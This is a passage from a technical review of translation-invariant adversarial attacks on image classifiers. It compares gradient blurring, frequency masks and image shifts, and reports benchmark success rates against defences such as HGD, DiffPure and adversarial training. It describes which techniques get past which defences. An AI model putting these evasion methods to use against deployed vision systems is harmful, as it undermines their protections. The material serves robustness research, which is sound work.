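The eight defences are also not eight independent tests. Two are versions of the same network trained in nearly the same way, and R&P contains another of the eight. Five of them (the three ensemble-trained networks, R&P and HGD) include a component trained on unblurred one-step attacks, some of which were generated from Inception v3. FGSM images from Inception v3 were therefore close to what these defences had been trained to resist, and part of the blur's advantage may be that it produced a kind of perturbation absent from that training.

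The figures offer some support for this. TI-FGSM's gain over FGSM was between 12.6 and 16.3 points on those five defences, but 11.9 on TVM and 5.6 on JPEG compression, neither of which requires training on adversarial examples. The choice of surrogate mattered little. The average gain was 12.1 points from Inception v4 and 13.0 from Inception v3, although neither HGD's published training set nor the three networks' training used Inception v4. So if familiarity matters, it is familiarity with the fine-grained pattern rather than with a particular surrogate. Training a defence on blurred attacks and measuring how much of the gain remains would test this.

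### What became of the defences

Several of these defences had already failed against attackers with full access. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes how to get around steps that hide or randomise the gradient. For JPEG compression, the attacker applies the real compression in the forward pass but computes the gradient as if compression left the image unchanged. For R&P, averaging gradients over random resizings cut accuracy to 0% at a budget of about 8. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) also cut HGD's accuracy to 0%, at a budget of 4, using ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together.

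Dong and colleagues knew of this general weakness and asked whether the defences at least resisted transferred attacks. Athalye and Carlini had written that, in their experience, defences that fail in the white-box setting tend to fail in the black-box setting too, and the 82% success rate supports this. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* had already reported an average success rate of 73.0% against the top three competition defences and three baseline models, compared with 66.4% for the competition's winning attack. One of those baselines was an undefended Inception v3, so the 73.0% is not directly comparable with the 82%.

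In a note added in April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged that newer transfer attacks had cut the accuracy of their best ImageNet model to 22% at a budget of 16. They considered their method superseded by training on multi-step attacks, which by then worked at ImageNet scale. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) tested 16 models, including an ensemble-trained network and models defended with JPEG compression or R&P, and also found adversarially trained models the most robust.

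TI-FGSM succeeds far less often against models with that stronger training. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran it from an undefended surrogate against three ResNets with standard multi-step adversarial training, and it succeeded between 2.3% and 2.8% of the time. It succeeded about 1% of the time on four larger models with more elaborate training. Their perturbation budget was 4, a quarter of the one in the 2019 experiments, so the drop reflects smaller perturbations as well as better defences. They argue that researchers have mostly tested transfer attacks on weak defences with generous budgets, and that conclusions from such tests do not hold for stronger models. Researchers still test attacks on the older defences. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), for example, includes HGD alongside newer methods such as purifying the image with a diffusion model.

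## Experiments that separate shifting from smoothing

Averaging shifted copies of a gradient is the same arithmetic as blurring it, so comparing attacks with and without the blur can't show why the blur improves transfer. The perturbation may transfer better because it tolerates small shifts, which was the aim of the derivation, or because the blur removes fine detail, in which case shift tolerance is irrelevant. Researchers have tested these explanations by filtering perturbations without reference to shifts, and by shifting images without blurring the gradient.

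### Spatial frequency and low-pass filtering

Spatial frequency describes how quickly pixel values change across an image. A clear sky contains mostly low frequencies, and a checkerboard of single pixels contains very high ones. The Fourier transform and the related discrete cosine transform (DCT) express an image, a gradient or a perturbation as a sum of waves with different frequencies and directions. A low-pass filter keeps the low-frequency waves and weakens or removes the high-frequency ones. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues, 2021) uses the most abrupt kind, which sets every Fourier coefficient above a chosen frequency to zero and converts the result back into pixels.

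Convolution with a Gaussian is a gentler low-pass filter. Convolving a ripple with a symmetric kernel keeps its wavelength and multiplies its strength by a fixed factor. For a Gaussian with a standard deviation of σ pixels and a ripple of f cycles per pixel, that factor is

$$\hat{W}(f) = e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}$$

The 15 by 15 Gaussian kernel with σ = 7/3 pixels, the width that later code libraries use, keeps about 89% of the amplitude of a gradient ripple with a wavelength of 30 pixels, 47% at 12 pixels, and less than 0.1% at 4 pixels. The uniform kernel of the same size is a worse filter because it inverts some ripples. One with a wavelength of 10 pixels comes out inverted at 22% of its original amplitude, which may partly explain why the uniform kernel did worst in the 2019 experiments.

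The translation-invariant attacks blur the gradient and then take its sign, which creates sharp edges between patches of +1 and −1. These edges reintroduce some fine detail, so the final perturbation is mostly, but not entirely, coarse.

Coarseness and tolerance to shifts are also hard to separate. Moving a ripple by half its wavelength swaps its peaks and troughs, so a 7-pixel shift reverses a ripple with a 14-pixel wavelength but changes one with a 100-pixel wavelength much less. A coarse perturbation therefore tolerates small shifts even if the attacker didn't design it to.

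### Earlier attacks that smoothed the perturbation

At least two groups had smoothed perturbations before Dong and colleagues derived the blur from shifts. In 2018 Zhou, Hou and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, added two terms to the loss that the attack maximises. One rewards large changes in the network's internal features. The other rewards smoothness:

$$\eta \sum_i \big| (w * \delta)_i \big|$$

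Here δ is the perturbation and w is a 3 by 3 kernel that averages neighbouring pixels. Neighbouring changes of opposite sign cancel in the average, so the term favours perturbations that change neighbouring pixels in the same direction. The reasoning was that neighbouring pixels in photographs are similar and a network's learned kernels reflect this, so successive layers smooth away any fine-grained perturbation.

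Zhou and colleagues added only the smoothness term to an iterative attack, with Inception v3 as the surrogate. The attack then fooled all four adversarially trained targets more often. Among the undefended targets, it caused more errors in ResNet v2 but slightly fewer in Inception v4 and Inception ResNet v2. It also succeeded less often on the surrogate, which they attributed to the loss of subtle perturbations that suit that network. Larger averaging windows, up to 9 by 9, slightly weakened the full attack on every model. In the 2019 experiments, by contrast, success on defended models rose until the kernel reached 15 by 15.

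The other precursor blurred the gradient itself. In *CAAD 2018*, Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018) describe the entries that won both attack tracks in a successor to the 2017 competition, which had a fixed perturbation budget of 32 and allowed about one second of computing time per image. Their untargeted entry used a network trained to produce perturbations, but their targeted entry was MI-FGSM with random resizing and a Gaussian filter on the gradient. Dong and colleagues later called essentially this combination TI-DIM. The table gives targeted success rates in percent after ten steps.

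| Attack | NASNet (undefended) | Denoiser that won in 2017 | Random resizing defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 0.12 | 0 | 0.05 |
| With random resizing and padding | 0.86 | 0.05 | 17.6 |
| With blurring | 29.6 | 62.9 | 45.3 |
| With both | 45.9 | 62.0 | 58.4 |

Random resizing alone achieved targeted transfer, but slowly. After 1,000 steps it reached 71.5% on NASNet and 68.9% on the denoiser. Blurring achieved much of this transfer in ten steps. The team had expected smoother gradients to generalise better but called the size of the effect "not well-understood".

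The gain on NASNet, an undefended network, was almost 30 points here, whereas the gains on undefended Inception networks in the 2019 experiments were small. Several differences in the settings could matter. The attack here was targeted, its budget was twice as large, and four of the five surrogates were adversarially trained.

Support also came from an attack that does not depend on transfer. In *Guessing Smart*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) noted that most of the winning 2017 defences removed high-frequency noise, and suggested that coarse perturbations might get past them. Their attack makes random guesses, queries the target and keeps the guesses that work. Drawing the guesses from a smooth noise pattern raised its targeted success rate within 15,000 queries from 33% to 57%. But the target was an undefended Inception v3, so the improvement cannot have come from getting past a filter.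 Coarse patterns may be more harmful to the network, or there may be fewer of them to search through.

### The same attack under four frequency masks

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, set out to resolve this ambiguity. They ran one attack, MI-FGSM, while restricting its perturbation to different parts of the frequency spectrum. The restriction transforms the perturbation with the DCT, multiplies it by a mask M of zeros and ones, and transforms it back:

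$$\mathrm{FreqMask}(\delta) = \mathrm{IDCT}\big(M \odot \mathrm{DCT}(\delta)\big)$$

At each step the attack uses the gradient of J(x + FreqMask(δ), y) with respect to δ. By the chain rule, this is the ordinary image gradient with the same mask applied to it, so the attack masks the gradient at the same point where a translation-invariant attack convolves it with a kernel. The attack then also masks the finished perturbation, which removes the sharp edges that the sign function creates.

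One mask kept the lowest frequencies, one the highest, one a middle band and one a random selection. For each n (256, 128, 64 or 32), all four masks kept n² of the 299² components, which is 18.3% at n = 128. If the benefit came from a smaller search space, all four masks should have helped.

The main target was the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2, alone or behind one of four preprocessors from the top entries in the 2017 competition. These were the learned denoiser, a median filter, random resizing and padding, and a mixture of shearing, shifting, zooming and rotation. NASNet was the undefended target. The surrogates for the transfer tests were an ordinary Inception v3, an adversarially trained Inception v3, a group of three ordinary networks, and a group of three adversarially trained networks. Untargeted attacks had a perturbation budget of 16 and took one or ten steps, while targeted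 attacks had a budget of 32 and took ten steps.

The low-frequency mask beat the other three in every comparison of averaged results. Whether it also beat the unmasked attack depended on the target.

| Surrogate | Target | Low-frequency mask compared with no mask |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble-trained network | The same network | Better with one step and in targeted attacks, no better with ten untargeted steps |
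| Ensemble-trained network | The same network behind a preprocessor | Much better |
| Four separate surrogates | Ensemble-trained network, with and without preprocessors | Much better in untargeted attacks; targeted attacks still failed |
| NASNet | The same network | Worse |
| Undefended networks | NASNet | No better |

The preprocessors added almost no protection against low-frequency perturbations. The denoiser that had won the competition added none when the attacker had access to the network behind it. Sharma and colleagues found that, with adversarially trained surrogates, the defended models were about as easy to fool as NASNet. They concluded that adversarial training had removed vulnerabilities to fine detail but left the coarse ones largely untouched. Undefended networks share weaknesses at all frequencies, so removing fine detail from an attack on them has no benefit.

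A larger perturbation cannot explain the one-step gains, because an unmasked one-step attack already moves nearly every pixel by the full budget, and removing frequency components can only reduce the L2 norm.

Repeating the tests with a 7 by 7 Gaussian filter, and again by shrinking and re-enlarging the perturbation, gave the same pattern as the low-frequency mask. The central 2019 result for TI-FGSM, a large gain on defended models and a small one on most undefended models, therefore also appears in experiments that do not involve shifts.

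This does not quite rule out the shift explanation, since coarse perturbations survive shifts anyway. But the mask with n = 128 allows fairly fine perturbations. It keeps ripples as short as 4.7 pixels, which the 15 by 15 Gaussian would almost erase, and nearly nine-tenths of the components it keeps have a wavelength below 14 pixels in at least one direction. A shift of a few pixels would misalign many of these ripples, yet the mask still greatly improved transfer to defended models. The perturbations may have been coarser than the mask required, though, because a count of components doesn't measure their strength. The preprocessor results are also evidence against the shift explanation. The denoiser and the median filter don't move the image, two of the others do, and low-frequency perturbations got past all four.

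### Why the effect disappeared on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10's small images, the attack was weaker when restricted to low frequencies. The target was the PGD-trained model of Mądry and colleagues, which mislabels 12.9% of clean test images. The table gives error rates in percent after ten attack steps with a budget of 8.

| Components kept per side | From an undefended copy | From an adversarially trained copy | Full access |
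|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (all) | 14.4 | 38.1 | 54.6 |
| 24 | 14.4 | 33.1 | 48.1 |
| 16 | 14.4 | 28.8 | 46.4 |
| 8 | 14.4 | 25.4 | 37.0 |
| 4 | 14.0 | 20.0 | 26.5 |

Sharma and colleagues attribute this to image size, since the spectrum of a 32 by 32 pixel image can't vary much. Their narrowest ImageNet mask keeps 32 frequency components per side, which would include every component of a CIFAR-10 image.

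Image size is probably not the only factor. Bernhard and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers at the same resolution, and found that the useful information in SVHN lies mostly at low frequencies, whereas in CIFAR-10 it is spread over low and high frequencies. They then trained networks to give similar outputs for an image and its low-pass version. This training gave 41% accuracy under a PGD attack on SVHN but no robustness on CIFAR-10.

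The defences also differed. The ImageNet target was trained on one-step adversarial examples and the CIFAR-10 target on multi-step ones, which may cover coarse directions more thoroughly. Sharma and colleagues leave open whether low-frequency robustness is intrinsically hard to achieve or whether adversarial training just rarely produces low-frequency perturbations. Their CIFAR-10 test can't settle this because it changes both the image size and the training method.

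Bernhard and colleagues found that perturbations made on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network spread fairly evenly over the spectrum, so adversarial noise is not inherently high-frequency. They also found that perturbations made on networks trained only on high frequencies transferred poorly to ordinary networks. The ImageNet experiments support a narrower claim, that particular defences had learned to resist high-frequency perturbations and that an attack can evade those defences by avoiding high frequencies.

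### Smooth perturbations are easier to see

The coarse perturbations were also easier to see. Sharma and colleagues judged those with n of 128 or less to be perceptible at a budget of 16, and unmasked perturbations to be imperceptible even at 32. They based this on example images, without a formal test on viewers. The subjects of the pictures, such as a standing woman, were still recognizable.

Blurring the gradient weakens the usual justification for the L-infinity budget, because changes that pass for slight noise when they are fine-grained are easier to see as broad patches. A blurred attack may therefore owe some of its success to more visible perturbations, and the L-infinity norm does not measure that difference. A fair comparison of blurred and plain attacks would have to match how visible the perturbations are, but the 2019 experiments matched only the largest change per pixel.

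### Attacks that shift the image itself

If tolerance to shifts matters, an attacker who shifts the image should do at least as well as one who blurs the gradient. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) report that they found translating the input "more effective" than convolving gradients, so their benchmark, TA-Bench, implements the translation-invariant attack that way. They mention this finding to explain an implementation choice, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison would be.

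The ten networks that TA-Bench attacks are all undefended, so the benchmark would miss blurring's main advantage, which is against defended models. The finding still weakens the original argument for the shortcut. Dong and colleagues wanted to avoid computing 225 gradients per step, but TA-Bench draws only one altered copy per step and lets the averaging happen over the run's 100 steps. Real shifts then need no more gradients than the blur does.

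The spatial invariance diversity attack (SID), from *Leveraging Spatial Invariance to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, moves the image much further. It assumes that a network has learned to recognise an object at many positions, and that a perturbation computed at one position exploits only part of what the network has learned. At each step, SID computes 20 gradients on copies shrunk by up to 10% and placed at random within the original frame, so a 299-pixel image can move by up to about 30 pixels. It also flips the copies and blends small versions of the whole picture into parts of them. The table gives success rates in percent for attacks computed on Inception v3 with a perturbation budget of 16. Every attack uses momentum, and the blur is a 7 by 7 Gaussian.

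| Target | Blurring only | SID | SID with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 52.5 | 97.3 | 95.8 |
| ResNet v2-50 | 46.6 | 93.9 | 89.9 |
| ResNet v2-152 | 40.7 | 92.0 | 87.6 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 45.7 | 95.7 | 92.4 |
| ViT-B (a vision transformer) | 25.6 | 58.1 | 64.3 |
| Ensemble-trained Inception v3, first version | 30.0 | 77.3 | 83.9 |
| Ensemble-trained Inception v3, second version | 29.8 | 73.6 | 81.7 |
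| Ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 | 19.7 | 52.8 | 70.1 |

SID's large lead over blurring is weak evidence about the effect of shifts, because SID computes 20 times as many gradients and its other transformations contribute a good deal. In the paper's breakdown, blending mattered more on undefended models, while shrinking and repositioning mattered more on adversarially trained ones. The 7 by 7 kernel is also smaller than the one Dong and colleagues recommended for attacking defended targets.

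The last two columns are more informative. Adding the blur to SID raised success on the three adversarially trained networks by 6.6, 8.1 and 17.3 points and lowered it on the four undefended convolutional networks by between 1.5 and 4.4. If the blur worked by imitating shifts, it should have changed very little, because a 7 by 7 kernel approximates shifts of at most 3 pixels and SID already moves the image by far more than that. Sharma and colleagues' account of the removal of fine detail predicts this pattern of gains and losses, except for the vision transformer, which has no defence but gained 6.2 points.

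### Resizing, shifting and adversarially trained surrogates

*The Scissors Effect*, by Yuhang Jiang and Xiaojing Chen, separates shifting from other transformations and measures the effect of input diversity when the surrogate is adversarially trained. Input diversity raised MI-FGSM's average success rate against four undefended ImageNet targets from 44.0% to 58.6% when the surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% when the surrogate was an adversarially trained one.

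Input diversity both resizes and moves the image, so the experiment tested the attack with each change alone, with both, and with neither. It used two undefended and four adversarially trained surrogates, three targets for each surrogate, and 1,000 images. The figures are average success rates in percent.

| Surrogates | Neither | Resizing only | Shifting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 47.3 | 53.0 | 57.1 | 60.2 |
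| Adversarially trained | 73.5 | 64.0 | 71.4 | 61.5 |

For undefended surrogates, shifting added 9.8 points without resizing and 7.2 with it, an average of 8.5. For adversarially trained surrogates, shifting subtracted 2.3 points on average. The 95% intervals around both averages exclude zero by a wide margin.

An 8.5-point gain would be impossible if networks were exactly shift-invariant, so real networks evidently depart from shift invariance enough to affect transfer. The gain also appeared between undefended models, where Sharma and colleagues found no benefit from low frequencies and the 2019 blur usually added only a few points. So shifting the image has a benefit that blurring the gradient seems largely not to provide. However, the studies used different networks, and averaging over shifts still smooths any part of the gradient that stays fixed to the pixel grid.

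Resizing was the more harmful change for adversarially trained surrogates, which lost 9.7 points on average. It involves interpolation, which acts as a low-pass filter, and stronger filtering did more harm. In a separate run with input diversity, the adversarially trained surrogate lost 10.4 points with bilinear interpolation and 5.1 with bicubic interpolation, which filters less. The undefended surrogate gained 14.9 and 13.3 points, respectively.

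Blurring with a kernel was even worse, although Jiang and Chen tested it on only one adversarially trained surrogate and one target, the transformer Swin-B. TI-FGSM with a 5 by 5 kernel succeeded 49.2% of the time, compared with 67.6% for the unblurred attack. Jiang and Chen conclude that the kernel over-smooths a gradient that is already smooth.

The kernel may not account for all of the 18.4-point drop in success. Their core experiments used Torchattacks, whose TIFGSM function applies input diversity half the time unless the user turns it off. At that setting, input diversity alone reduced success on this pair to 60.7%. If they kept the default, the kernel's share would be closer to 11.5 points, and any difference in momentum would also change the figure.

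### Bias and variance in the gradient

The proposed explanation for the split between surrogates is that averaging over randomly transformed copies lowers the variance of the attack's direction but biases it away from the original gradient. Averaging should therefore help only when there is a lot of noise to remove.

They measured both the variance and the bias of the averaged gradient. For each surrogate, they computed 20 gradients under input diversity and estimated the variance of their average. They divided this by the noise in a single ordinary gradient, which they estimated from tiny random changes to the image. A ratio below 1 means averaging made the direction steadier. The bias is the distance between the averaged gradient and the original gradient, as a fraction of the original's length.

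| Surrogate | Signal-to-noise ratio | Variance ratio | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, undefended | 0.2 | 0.036 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-50, undefended | 1.0 | 0.057 | 0.93 |
| ViT-B/16, undefended | 10.1 | 0.516 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained with a budget of 4 | 37.3 | 1.384 | 0.92 |
| ViT-B, adversarially trained | 6,501.9 | 134.5 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained with a budget of 8 | 0.4 | 0.027 | 0.95 |

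The variance ratio was below 1 for all six undefended surrogates and above 1 for eight of the nine adversarially trained ones, while the bias was similar in both groups. The adversarially trained surrogates had almost no gradient noise to average away, so the random transformations became the main source of noise.

The last row is the exception. By these measurements, the ResNet-50 trained with a budget of 8 should have benefited from input diversity as an undefended network does, but it lost 6.6 points. Some factor that neither quantity captures caused this loss.

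Jiang and Chen also built a simple model of the trade, and it suits blurring rather better than the resizing they designed it for. It assumes that the gradient is a signal plus independent noise at each pixel, with a signal-to-noise ratio of ρ, and that the transformation is a fixed linear operation. Random resizing isn't one, but convolution with a kernel is. The model scores how well the attack's direction lines up with the signal, with 1 as a perfect match. For a single blurred gradient, the scores before and after blurring are

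$$A_{\text{plain}} = \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}}, \qquad A_{\text{blurred}} = \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \kappa/(g\rho)}}$$

Here c is the cosine of the angle between the blurred and unblurred signal, and g is the share of the signal's squared length that remains after the blur. The constant κ is the share of the noise variance that remains, about 0.015 for the 15 by 15 Gaussian with σ = 7/3. With c = 0.9 and g = 0.6, values chosen only for illustration, blurring raises the score from 0.71 to 0.89 at the undefended ResNet-50's ratio of 1.0, but lowers it from 0.99 to 0.90 at the ratio of 37.3 in the table. With these values, blurring lowers the score once the ratio exceeds about 4.

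The model leaves out the sign function and assumes that the target's weak direction is the same as the surrogate's signal. The second assumption is a serious limitation because, for a fixed surrogate, the model predicts that blurring has the same effect for every target. But in both the 2019 experiments and the frequency-mask experiments, the gains were large on defended targets and small or absent on most undefended ones. Noise in the surrogate's gradient can explain why the choice of surrogate matters, but the explanation must also include the target's sensitivity to different frequencies.

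Jiang and Chen present the mechanism as a candidate and report where it fails. They found that no fixed linear operator describes resized gradients well, and a threshold derived from their theory predicted the right direction for only two of seven surrogates that they had not used to develop it. They also measured variance with 20 draws per image, whereas the attack uses one per step. Their claims cover only networks trained against L-infinity attacks, and they didn't test ensembles of surrogates. The effect was several times smaller on 32-pixel images and nearly vanished on CIFAR-100 at their default setting.

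### Fine detail and image regions

Dong and colleagues explained their results by the regions of an image that a model relies on, which differ between defended and undefended models. This explanation is compatible with the frequency account, which concerns how fine the harmful pattern is rather than where it lies in the image. Bernhard and colleagues note from earlier studies that adversarial training may push a model towards coarse shapes, which would probably also change its attention map. Adversarial training could then cause both the difference in maps and the benefit of blurring, without the maps explaining the benefit.

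The region account does less well as an explanation of transfer. A one-step attack on the ensemble-trained network worked better when restricted to low frequencies, even when that network was its own surrogate, and a model can't rely on different regions from itself. Also, if defended and undefended models rely on different regions, blurring should help a perturbation made on an adversarially trained surrogate transfer to an undefended target. On the one pair that Jiang and Chen tested, blurring made transfer much worse. Regions could still play a smaller role, since none of these studies measured how far two models' regions overlap.

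An experiment to separate the frequency account from the region account would need a defended model that resists coarse perturbations. An experimenter could train one copy of a network on ordinary adversarial examples and another on a mixture that includes low-pass ones, then measure how much each copy's attention maps overlap with those of an undefended surrogate. If the frequency account is right, blurring the gradient should lose most of its advantage against the second copy, even if both copies' maps differ from the surrogate's by the same amount. If the region account is right, the advantage should persist as long as the maps differ.

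The experimenter could also use the same two targets to test shifts, attacking each at matched visibility with the plain gradient, the exact average over 225 shifted images, the blurred gradient, and the exact average blurred afterwards. The exact average keeps fine detail that moves with the picture, while the blur removes it. If the exact average did as well as the blurred gradient against the first copy, tolerance to shifts would be enough to explain the 2019 results. If it did well only after blurring, the removal of fine detail would be the better explanation.

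## Benchmarks that run the attacks under one protocol

Most published success rates for transfer attacks come from researchers who tested their own attack and chose the surrogate, targets and competing attacks. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and a new attack can look better than it is if its competitors ran with worse settings. Benchmarks try to avoid this by running many attacks in one code base, on the same images and models.

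The number of gradients per step often differs between attacks. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared input diversity with variance tuning, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. From Inception v3 to ResNet-50, variance tuning with 20 copies per step succeeded 68.6% of the time, and input diversity with one copy succeeded 65.4% of the time. When both attacks used 20 copies, input diversity reached 76.5%. In TA-Bench, Li and colleagues tested variance tuning and two other attacks that average many gradients. They compared each attack with a simple baseline that used the same kind of altered copies and the same number of gradients. The baselines did better, which suggests that most of the benefit came from plain averaging.

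The number of steps also affects how attacks compare. Zhao and colleagues found that momentum attacks peak within about ten steps and can then get worse, while attacks that transform the image need around 50 steps to converge. A ten-step comparison therefore favours momentum attacks.

Test protocols also differ in ways that are easy to overlook. In many papers, adversarial images go straight into the target model without the resizing and cropping that a deployed model would apply. When Li and colleagues restored this step, the targets' average accuracy under I-FGSM rose from 86.2% to 87.8%. Wang and colleagues point out that some studies test images with fractional pixel values, which an ordinary image file can't store. They also note that the ResNet weights in torchvision, a standard model library, have changed and that the new ones are more robust. Two papers that name ResNet-50 as a target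 may therefore have attacked models with different weights.

### The blur compared with MI-FGSM

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues gives the clearest recent comparison of an attack with and without the blur. They shrank the 1,000 images from the 2017 competition from 299 to 224 pixels a side and attacked a ResNet-50 surrogate with ten steps of 1.6 and a perturbation budget of 16. The seven other undefended models are three convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3) and four vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin), which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another using a mechanism called attention.

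The benchmark also has five defended models. One is adversarially trained, and another uses HGD, the denoiser that won the 2017 competition. The third uses randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote. The fourth uses NRP, a network trained to clean adversarial images. The fifth uses DiffPure, which adds noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and, ideally, the perturbation with it.

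The benchmark's translation-invariant attack, TIM, adds a Gaussian blur to MI-FGSM, so it corresponds to TI-MI-FGSM in the 2019 paper. The fair baseline is therefore MI-FGSM. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Target | MI-FGSM | TIM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57.9 | 57.9 | 0.0 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 53.4 | 46.9 | −6.5 |
| Inception v3 | 37.4 | 38.9 | +1.5 |
| ViT | 14.5 | 15.3 | +0.8 |
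| PiT | 22.5 | 16.5 | −6.0 |
| Visformer | 26.2 | 23.2 | −3.0 |
| Swin | 28.1 | 19.0 | −9.1 |
| **Average, undefended** | **34.3** | **31.1** | **−3.2** |
| Adversarially trained | 40.6 | 41.7 | +1.1 |
| HGD | 17.9 | 25.4 | +7.5 |
| Randomised smoothing | 27.4 | 32.5 | +5.1 |
| NRP | 58.5 | 56.6 | −1.9 |
| DiffPure | 13.3 | 32.3 | +19.0 |
| **Average, defended** | **31.5** | **37.7** | **+6.2** |

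The two averages in bold are calculated from Wang and colleagues' figures for each target, and don't appear in their paper. Their own overall averages, 38.3% for MI-FGSM and 38.8% for TIM, also include the surrogate, which both attacks fool almost every time. In those averages the blur seems to make almost no difference, because its losses on undefended models and gains on defended ones nearly cancel.

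With 1,000 images, changes of less than about four points could be due to chance. That leaves clear losses on MobileNet-v2, PiT and Swin, and clear gains on HGD, randomised smoothing and DiffPure. DiffPure accounts for more than 60% of the total gain on the defences, and the average over the other four rises only from 36.1% to 39.1%.

The figures for the adversarially trained model are a poor measure of either attack. Even I-FGSM, which transfers worst in this benchmark, scores 39.7% on it. The model probably mislabels most of the images in that 39.7% without any attack, and the benchmark does not subtract such errors.

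Zhao and colleagues argue that DiffPure and NRP differ because defences overfit to the kind of perturbation used in building them. DiffPure works by adding and removing fine-grained noise, so it is weak against coarse perturbations. NRP was trained on coarse perturbations and removes them well, but it often fails on fine-grained ones. The blur makes a perturbation coarser, and it raised attack success on DiffPure by 19 points but did not raise it on NRP.

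The drop in success on undefended models seems to conflict with the 2019 experiments, where the blur raised MI-FGSM's success whenever the surrogate and the undefended target were different models. Kernel size is a likely reason. Dong and colleagues used a 7 by 7 kernel for undefended targets and a 15 by 15 kernel for defended ones, whereas Wang and colleagues list one version of the attack for all targets and specify the kernel size only in their code. The same kernel also spans about a third more of the width and height of a 224-pixel image than of a 299-pixel one.

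Image size may explain both why the blur helped so much on VGG-16 in 2019 and why it added nothing here. Wang and colleagues shrank the images before the attack, so no later resizing removed fine detail from the unblurred perturbation. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the two experiments also used different surrogates.

### How much of the gain comes from momentum

TIM uses both momentum and the blur, so comparing it with a plain gradient attack wrongly attributes the effect of momentum to the blur. The averages below are in percent. The first two columns are calculated from Wang and colleagues' figures for each target, and the last is their own average, which includes the surrogate.

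| Attack | Seven undefended targets | Five defended targets | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 28.5 | 28.9 | 30.3 |
| I-FGSM | 19.6 | 24.6 | 27.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 34.3 | 31.5 | 38.3 |
| TIM | 31.1 | 37.7 | 38.8 |
| DIM (input diversity) | 50.9 | 38.1 | 49.6 |
| OPS | 96.5 | 82.0 | 91.2 |

TIM's overall average is 11.1 points higher than I-FGSM's, with momentum adding 10.6 points and the blur 0.5. On the undefended targets, momentum adds 14.7 points and the blur subtracts 3.2. On the defended targets, the two contribute about equally, with momentum adding 7.0 points and the blur 6.2. DiffPure is again the exception, with momentum adding 4.6 points and the blur 19.0.

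These shares depend on adding momentum before the blur. The blur's share might be larger if it were added first, but neither the benchmark nor the 2019 paper includes a multi-step blurred attack without momentum to test this.

Including the surrogate in the average also understates plain FGSM's lead over plain I-FGSM. FGSM fools the surrogate 49.2% of the time and I-FGSM 99.6%, which reduces FGSM's lead from 7.0 points over the 12 other models to 2.6 points overall.

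### Where the attack ranks

TIM has the lowest overall average of the 19 input transformations that Wang and colleagues tested. It ranks last on the undefended targets and 15th on the defended ones. The best attack, OPS, is far ahead on both.

However, the ranked attacks use different amounts of computation. Wang and colleagues fix the number of steps but not the number of gradients per step. TIM needs one gradient per step, while OPS and several other high-ranking attacks combine gradients from many altered copies of the image. Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report how much computation is used.

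Input diversity is a fairer comparison because it also needs only one gradient per step. It beat the blur on all seven undefended targets, by an average of almost 20 points. The two were nearly level overall on the defended targets, although input diversity did much better against HGD (42.0% vs. 25.4%) and the blur did much better against DiffPure (32.3% vs. 19.9%). They were also close on defended targets in 2019 with a ResNet surrogate, but the blur had a larger lead with Inception surrogates.

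The blur may still be useful as an addition to other attacks, even though it ranks low as a separate attack. The best results in 2019 came from combining it with input diversity, and Wang and colleagues did not test that combination. Attackers have little reason to use the blur alone, since adding it to another attack takes almost no extra computation.

The patch-wise attack is a useful comparison because it smooths the perturbation without using shifted images. Wang and colleagues' version has no momentum. Like TIM, it did better than MI-FGSM against DiffPure (38.3%) and randomised smoothing (35.0%) and worse on PiT (16.9%) and Swin (20.6%). This suggests that smoothing causes much of TIM's pattern of gains and losses. The resemblance is only partial, because the patch-wise attack also did far better than TIM or MI-FGSM on VGG-16 (74.9%) and Inception v3 (57.9%).

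### Benchmarks that shift the image instead

Two benchmarks from 2023, one by Zhao and colleagues and one by Li and colleagues, rank the translation-invariant attack much higher, but they test a different algorithm. In both, the attack shifts the image at random before computing the gradient, instead of blurring the gradient afterwards.

| | Wang and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Li and colleagues (TA-Bench) |
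|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Gaussian blur of the gradient | Random shifts of up to 2 pixels | Random shifts of up to 3 pixels |
| Gradients per step | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Steps | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Budget | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Momentum | Yes | No | In some combinations |
| Fair baseline | MI-FGSM | PGD | The same combination without shifts |

Zhao and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the main surrogate and 5,000 images that their convolutional networks all classified correctly. Success rates in percent for four undefended targets and DiffPure were:

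| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception v3 | ViT | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.6 | 72.7 | 43.6 | 21.2 | 13.1 |
| MI-FGSM | 85.7 | 78.1 | 55.8 | 31.4 | 21.4 |
| Random shifts | 96.9 | 96.1 | 63.0 | 34.5 | 16.1 |
| Input diversity | 99.0 | 99.1 | 69.8 | 36.9 | 16.1 |

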